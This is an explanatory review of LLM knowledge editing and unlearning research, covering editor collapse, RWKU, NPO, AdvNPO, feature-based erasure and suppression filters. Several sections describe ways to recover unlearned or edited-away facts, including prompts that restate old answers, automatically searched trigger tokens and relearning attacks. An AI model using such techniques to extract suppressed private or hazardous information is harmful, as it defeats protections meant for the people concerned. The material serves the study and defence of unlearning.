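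| Method | ZsRE | FEVER | WikiBigEdit | UltraEditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1% | 6.4% | 63.2% | 4.5% |
| UltraEdit | 90.1% | 95.4% | 79.6% | 85.7% |
| StableEdit | 90.6% | 97.9% | 81.2% | 88.9% |

AlphaEdit's results vary widely between datasets, and on Mistral-7B it scored zero on all four. StableEdit scored 72.4% on Llama-3-8B after 500,000 edits from WikiBigEdit. The model's score on unrelated questions rose from 38.9% before editing to 53.8%. Edits that changed only their target facts would have left that score unchanged, so editing probably also made the model better at the benchmark's style of question.

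UltraEdit and StableEdit both calculate how each value should move, subtract the running average of all movements so far, and rescale the remainder. This removes the direction that the edits have in common. In GPT-J, consecutive updates were nearly at right angles to each other when this step was included and far from right angles when it was left out, which fits the point that aligned shifts do the most harm.

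The step may also be needed for the edits to work at all. Without it, StableEdit's success rate on Mistral-7B fell from 78.9% to 39.1%, the same as the unedited model's, so the edits apparently had almost no effect, good or bad.

Harder tests can reveal damage much sooner. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), a new editor called RoSE scored 67.3% on an instruction-following test after 20 consecutive edits to Llama-3.1-8B, but 59.2% after 40. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) gives another explanation for collapse, which is that repeated edits distort the dominant directions in the weight matrices, on which a model's general abilities depend.

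Superposition explains how a ROME-type update affects other facts, but not why one update rule fails after 2,000 edits while another still works after 10,000 in the same model, with the same initial overlaps. Calling superposition "the fundamental reason" is therefore too strong, because the update rule largely determines how soon this interference ruins the model.

### When the old answer comes back

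An edit can also fail without interference from later edits. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, studied what they call superficial editing, in which a model gives the new answer to a plain question but returns to the old one when certain text is added. In the Tanzania example, the model would answer "Dodoma" unless a short description of Dar es Salaam came before the question.

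The researchers used three kinds of added text:

- a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, up to three sentences long
- the old answer, repeated several times
- a question that states the old fact, such as "Is Dar es Salaam the capital of Tanzania?"

On LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit scored 100% on efficacy, the standard test of whether the new answer has become more probable than the old one. When the Wikipedia summary was placed before the prompt, the model gave the old answer in 72.5% of test cases. Across three models and two datasets, this rate ranged from 27% to 73%.

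The researchers built the test sets by editing facts with ROME, MEMIT and an older method, MEND, and keeping only the cases in which the old answer came back, so these figures are not failure rates for edits in general. Because they did not use AlphaEdit for this selection, its score shows that prompts that bring back the old answer with other editors often do so with AlphaEdit too.

To find the cause, Xie and colleagues ran each edited model with and without the added text and copied internal vectors from one run into the other. In the early layers, the added text weakened the new answer at the subject's last token, but the new answer still ranked above the old one. The old answer overtook it in the later layers, at the final position. Some attention heads in those layers added the old answer, much like the memory heads in the group's earlier work.

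Switching off the heads that most strongly promoted the old answer helped only partly. In LLaMA3-8B after ROME edits, the old answer's probability fell from 57% to 36%, while the new answer's rose from 16% to 21%. The researchers also split each head's output matrix into separate directions, called singular vectors. Removing the 10% most responsible for the old answer reduced that answer's probability from 61% to 49%.

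Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads and directions contain the original knowledge. But all three kinds of added text mention or describe the old answer, so the heads may be copying it from the prompt. Putting a summary of Nairobi in front of the question about Tanzania could test this. If the model then answered "Nairobi", copying would be the better explanation.

The extension to unlearning partly avoids this problem. The researchers took 50 targets from RWKU, the group's unlearning benchmark, and trained LLaMA3.2-3B to make text about each one less probable. They kept questions the model then refused to answer and searched automatically for tokens that, when added to the question, made the model answer correctly. This left 50 questions about 26 targets. These tokens don't need to contain the answer, so copying is a less likely explanation.

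Again, some later attention heads promoted the original answer. Removing the top 10% of the responsible directions lowered the probability of that answer's first token from 54% to 29%. The sample is small and includes only successful attacks, so it cannot show how often unlearning fails. But in these cases, the model could still produce the information it had refused to give.

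## Whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it

People who say that a model has forgotten a fact can mean any of three things:

- The model declines to answer when someone asks in an ordinary way.
- Nobody can bring the model to answer, whether by rewording the question, attacking the model or training it a little more.
- The model behaves like one that never saw the data.

A model's refusal to answer is the easiest criterion to test but proves the least, since the refusing models that Xie and colleagues attacked could still produce the answers. No number of failed attempts to recover the knowledge can fully prove that it is unrecoverable. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) call a model retrained without the data the gold standard, but training one for comparison is usually too expensive.

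Unlearning can also suppress answers more than retraining without the data would. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) compared models on questions about the Harry Potter books. The model trained on the books gave the right answers an average probability of 0.59. A model retrained without the books still gave them 0.29, presumably because other texts discuss the books. Gradient ascent, an unlearning method, lowered the probability to 0.03. A probability so far below the retrained model's can reveal what someone asked the developer to remove.

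Matching the retrained model on a single measure is not enough either. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Zhao and colleagues tuned several unlearning methods so that their loss (prediction error) on the forgotten digits matched that of a retrained network. The resulting networks still behaved differently from the retrained one and from one another.

### Two hundred famous people

The group's main contribution to unlearning is RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning), the benchmark from which Xie and colleagues drew their targets. Jin, Cao and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS 2024. They chose 200 famous people as targets because many different models already have knowledge of them. If the target is Stephen King, unlearning should remove the model's knowledge of who wrote *The Shining* but not of who played Jack Torrance in the film.

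Earlier benchmarks usually supplied a forget corpus (the text to unlearn) and often a retain corpus (text representing what the model should keep), but RWKU supplies neither. Jin and colleagues argued that giving private text to the model again could leak it, and that nobody can trace every training document behind a fact. In their experiments, they had the model write descriptions of each target and used those as the forget corpus.

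The benchmark has 13,131 probes of the target knowledge: 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 plain questions and 6,984 adversarial versions, which reword, reverse or translate the question or use other tricks to get an answer. Another 11,379 probes test neighbouring knowledge. A membership-inference test also checks whether the model still shows signs of having been trained on text about the target. A low loss is one such sign, because models usually have a lower loss on text from their training data.

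Jin and colleagues compared several methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the forget corpus less probable. It has no natural stopping point, so the model can end up producing nonsense. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a brake. For a text $y$ that follows a prompt $x$, it minimizes

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)}$$

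where $r$ compares the text's probability now with its probability before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a constant. At the start $r$ is 1, and the method pushes the probability down exactly as gradient ascent does. The strength of the push is $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$ times the gradient-ascent push. With $\beta = 1$, a text that has become 100 times less probable therefore receives only about 2% of it.

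Rejection tuning instead trains the model to reply "I do not know the answer" to questions about the target. The simplest method, in-context unlearning, leaves the weights unchanged and instructs the model in the prompt to act as if it had forgotten.

These are the results for LLaMA3-8B, averaged over 100 targets that the researchers unlearned one at a time. Each score measures how much of the correct answer appears in the model's reply, so lower is better in the first three columns and higher is better in the last.

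| Method | Blanks | Questions | Adversarial | Neighbouring knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 |
| Rejection tuning | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 |
| In-context unlearning | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 |

Rejection tuning mostly taught the model to refuse questions. The model could still fill in most of the blanks, and its score on questions about neighbouring knowledge fell from 85.3 to 45.6, so it was refusing those too. NPO lowered all three kinds of target score, but it also lowered the neighbouring-knowledge score by 18 points.

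In-context unlearning got the lowest scores, though it changes no weights. The model still had all its knowledge about Stephen King, and anyone who deleted the instruction from the prompt would get it back. A low score on these probes therefore cannot show that a method has removed any knowledge.

The membership test does not settle whether unlearning removes knowledge, because its results can conflict with the model's scores on questions. When the researchers ran gradient ascent on Wikipedia text instead of the model's own descriptions, the loss on text about the target rose to 1,641, compared with 766 for unrelated text. This gap suggests thorough forgetting, but the model scored slightly higher on questions about the target (36.5) than it did after training on its own descriptions (31.6).

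Unlearning many people at once was harder. With gradient ascent, the model began to collapse at 30 targets, and NPO could not make the model forget the targets while preserving its other knowledge. Rejection tuning remained the most stable.

The researchers also trained only four consecutive layers at a time, and training the early layers worked best. They suggested that early layers may store more of the facts, or that training them distorts the meaning of the target's name. If the second explanation is right, someone could still retrieve the facts by describing King without naming him.

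### How far to trust the benchmark

RWKU scores answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. According to *Learning What to Forget* (2026), ROUGE-L gives low scores to correct answers that are worded differently and rewards generic ones, which can change how methods rank. Some later researchers use another language model to judge the answers instead.

The probes also favour LLaMA3-8B, because Jin and colleagues kept only those it could answer. The smaller Phi-3 Mini scored 47.4 on the questions before any unlearning, so a low score afterwards partly reflects questions it already could not answer.

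The famous people in RWKU may be poor stand-ins for private ones. Thousands of documents may mention Stephen King, while a private person's address might appear in one or two. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that highly memorized examples are generally harder to unlearn, so RWKU may exaggerate the difficulty of removing an address. In the paper's own experiments on invented authors, using a forget set chosen for its difficulty lowered average unlearning effectiveness across methods from 57.8 to 43.7. RWKU may also understate the difficulty of protecting private people, because a method does fairly well on it by removing 90% of what a model knows about a celebrity, even though leaving a single home address in place would be a failure.

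RWKU also cannot provide a retrained model for comparison, because the knowledge it tests comes from the model's original training, as *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) points out. Benchmarks built on invented facts can provide one, but models usually learn those facts in a short extra round of training, which may store them differently.

Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) present the most direct challenge in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*. They trained Qwen2.5 models to unlearn RWKU targets by rewarding different kinds of reply, and judged the replies on separate prompts. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a reward for refusing made the model refuse or avoid practically every prompt. A reward that discouraged refusals and penalized a list of forbidden words produced a model that still leaked information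 about the target in 45% of its replies. The RWKU forget score fell by similar amounts in the two cases, 0.26 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Scores on the benchmark have not clearly improved since 2024. Hu and colleagues retested older methods on LLaMA3-8B and compared them with SHRED. SHRED lowers the probability of only the most informative words in the forget corpus, such as names and dates. The average score over fill-in-the-blank items, questions and adversarial probes was 80.1 before unlearning. SHRED reduced it to 27.7, and an older method, CEU, reduced it to 26.5. CEU also preserved slightly more general ability, though it needed a retain corpus and SHRED did not.

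NPO's three scores in the original RWKU experiments average 26.4, about the same as these newer results, but in the retest it reached only 50.6. The two teams used different training settings, which evidently matter as much as the choice of method.

### Training a model to resist recovery

In *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024), presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, Yuan, Jin and colleagues found that automatically generated adversarial prompts could often bring back unlearned knowledge, even when the attacker had no access to the unlearned model. To reduce this weakness, they made the attack part of the training.

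Searching through all possible prompts would take too long. But any prompt affects the answer only by changing the model's internal vectors, so the researchers changed those directly. For a question $x$ with the unwanted answer $y$, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \kappa}\; \log p_\theta(y \mid x, \delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is a vector added to the residual stream at one layer, and $\kappa$ limits its size. Training alternates between two steps. The inner step searches for the $\delta$ within this limit that makes the old answer most likely. The outer step then updates the weights $\theta$ to make that answer improbable even when $\delta$ is added.

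Applying this to NPO gave a method called AdvNPO. In LLaMA3-8B, the average forget score was 40.3 after NPO and 15.5 after AdvNPO. The score for neighbouring knowledge, which started at 87.6, fell to 75.1 with NPO and to 63.3 with AdvNPO, about twice as large a drop. Adding a penalty for changing the model's other outputs recovered some of this loss, raising the neighbour score to 69.4, with a forget score of 19.5. Reasoning and factual accuracy on other subjects barely changed. The benefit was much smaller for gradient ascent, where the forget score fell from 68.4 to 57.2.

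Adding even a small random vector during training, without searching for a harmful direction, improved on ordinary unlearning. This suggests that ordinary methods suppress an answer only for inputs very close to those in training. Adversarial training protects against a wider range of changes, but only up to a chosen size at a chosen layer, so it may not protect against a different attack or further training of the weights.

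### Erasing features instead of neurons

All these methods train the model on examples and let training determine where the weights change. In 2025 the group went back to trying to find where a fact is stored and delete it there. This is hard to do with knowledge neurons, partly because degenerate neurons back each other up and partly because a single neuron responds to many unrelated facts. Gemma-2 2B, for example, has about 240,000 MLP neurons but learned from about two trillion tokens of text.

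Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, tried to separate these overlapping facts with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts a model's activation vector $h$ into a longer list of numbers $f$, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the vector from the list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

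The function $\sigma$ sets weak responses to zero. Each entry in $f$ is called a feature. The autoencoder has many features but can use only a few at a time, so each one tends to represent a single recurring pattern. If superposition packs many patterns into few neurons, the larger number of features lets the autoencoder represent those patterns separately.

To test this on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, the researchers set the most active features to zero, reconstructed the activations and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. The relative drop was about 0.85 for features taken from the residual stream after the MLP layer, about 1.9 times the drop for knowledge neurons. Removing only the most active feature caused a drop of about 0.6.

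A large drop does not show that the features belong to one fact, because suppressing a feature for "Tanzania" or "capital city" would also ruin the answer "Dodoma", along with many others. The test of specificity has the same limitation, because it grouped facts by five relations, such as employer and official language. Features responded strongly only when the input contained facts with those relations, whereas neurons responded to almost anything. So the features could distinguish official languages from other kinds of fact, but the experiment did not test whether they could distinguish Tanzania's official language from Kenya's.

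The group then used features to change weights with a method called FeatureEdit. It traces each feature back to the MLP activations it affects most and sets selected weights there to zero. The neuron-based method deletes all the output weights of each chosen neuron.

For the test, the researchers invented 1,500 private facts, such as a social security number for a fictional Alice, and wrote six phrasings of each. They taught the facts to the models by fine-tuning and then tried to erase them. These approximate results use the same scores as the group's earlier erasure experiment:

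| Score | FeatureEdit | Neuron-based erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (original question no longer answered) | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Generalization (rephrased question no longer answered) | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Locality (unrelated questions still answered) | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Relative change in perplexity | 0.1 | 0.3 |

FeatureEdit did better on every measure, with the largest gains in preserving unrelated answers and blocking rephrased questions. It is still far from usable for protecting privacy, because about three in ten rephrased questions retrieved the private fact and the model lost about three in ten unrelated answers.

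The scores also measure only whether the model answers, not whether someone could recover the fact by other means. The researchers could easily have made a stricter comparison, because they had the models from before the fine-tuning, which had never seen the invented numbers. If the erased model took as long to relearn Alice's number as the original took to learn it, that would be much better evidence of removal. Chen and colleagues describe their way of translating features into weight changes as suboptimal.

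### What later work recovered

Research from outside the group suggests that many unlearning methods mainly block access to knowledge. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examined six methods on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. After unlearning, the models relied less on the words in a question that had previously led them to the answer. Prompting could still recover much of the knowledge without changing the weights. Methods that suppressed every word in the text to be forgotten, including common words, damaged general performance. Zhang and colleagues concluded that current methods tend either to leave knowledge recoverable or to harm the model.

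Researchers have difficulty seeing what knowledge remains in a large model after unlearning. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two-layer networks that detect simple logical conditions, such as whether four particular inputs are all on. Researchers can read these conditions directly from the weights of such small networks.

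Gradient ascent made the networks stop detecting a chosen condition but left its encoding almost unchanged. The networks relearned to detect it in a median of nine passes through the original data. When the new training data did not include the condition, they still recovered it in 46% of runs. The weights moved back almost exactly along the path they had taken during unlearning, so random drift is an unlikely explanation.

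Kodama and colleagues also used distillation, training new networks to imitate the original on everything except the chosen condition. These networks had a different encoding, and none learned the condition within 60 passes through the full data. When trained on the missing condition alone, they learned it in 17 passes, compared with seven after gradient ascent. Logical conditions in a tiny network are very different from facts about Stephen King, but the experiment shows how a model can fail a test while keeping nearly all of the relevant structure.

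### Forgetting narrowly

Some failures come from the training examples more than from the method. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, objected that RWKU's reversed questions are not tied to specific facts and that its neighbour probes are not graded by how close they are to the target. Their own test, SUITE, covers four topics, including the 1986 Challenger disaster. For each of 25 facts about a topic, it includes direct questions, reversed questions and indirect questions that never name the topic. A fact counts as forgotten only if none of the model's answers reveals it.

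The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B to forget the Challenger disaster, first with direct questions only and then with SUITE's broader examples. The table gives the percentage of facts that the model still revealed:

| Method | Direct questions, narrow training | All questions, narrow training | All questions, SUITE training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| NPO | 16 | 96 | 12 |
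| RMU | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 4 | 0 |

After narrow training, NPO looked successful on direct questions, but the researchers could recover almost every fact by asking in other ways. Broader training examples largely fixed this for NPO but did not help RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal vectors when the target appears. Every capitalized "Challenger" triggered RMU, even in unrelated questions, but lowercase "challenger" did not. RMU, at least, seems to have targeted a word, which fits the RWKU team's suggestion that unlearning can distort a name and leave the facts intact.

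JensUn++, the researchers' own method, trains the model to refuse, using wording based on its replies to questions about things that don't exist. After unlearning all four topics in turn, the model still revealed 3% of the facts, compared with 29% with NPO. Adversarial questions not used in training did not raise this figure. Accuracy on the most closely related facts, such as the year of the shuttle's first flight, fell from 44.0% to 38.7% with JensUn++ and to 24.0% with NPO.

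These results show that refusal can be precise and hard to bypass with questions, but the weights may still contain the facts.

### Leaving data out, or settling for suppression

A developer who filters out certain texts before training doesn't need to remove their content from the model afterwards. Hubble, a set of models that Hu and colleagues used in their tests, includes 8-billion-parameter models trained from scratch with and without certain texts. When asked to continue passages containing facts about named entities, the model trained on those passages scored 1.00 for overlap with the original wording, while the model trained without them scored 0.12. The second model's general knowledge was no worse, as it scored 51.5% on MMLU and the first scored 50.1%.

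Several unlearning methods left the first model's score above 0.8, but SHRED reduced it to 0.11, matching the filtered model's score. However, the experiments on small networks showed that models with similar outputs can have different weights.

Filtering has to happen before training, so it cannot satisfy a later deletion request unless the developer retrains the model. The developer also has to find the relevant text, which may be feasible for a particular novel or a collection of papers on dangerous pathogens. Text containing facts mentioned in passing all over the internet is hard to trace, which is the same problem that led Jin and colleagues to leave a forget corpus out of RWKU.

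Suppression may be enough when a company runs the model on its own servers and wants it to stop discussing a subject. Balbastre and colleagues accept that some uses may permit or even require refusals, although they prefer models that give a useful general answer without the forbidden details. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, go further and build suppression into the system. They keep the original model to write draft replies and use an unlearned copy to check them. For each draft, the system computes

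$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{unlearned}}(y_t)\right]$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th of the draft's $n$ tokens, and each probability takes account of the prompt and the tokens before it. A high $G$ means that the original model finds the draft much more probable than the unlearned copy does, so the draft probably contains something the copy was supposed to forget. The system rejects it and tries again without the words that caused the problem.

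Tiwary and colleagues also propose $G$ as evidence that a provider could offer to someone who has asked for deletion. It shows that the two models treat that person's data differently, but not that the data is gone. The provider still runs the original model, which retains everything it learned. The design protects the person only as long as every reply passes through the filter, and anyone who obtained the original weights could leave the filter out.
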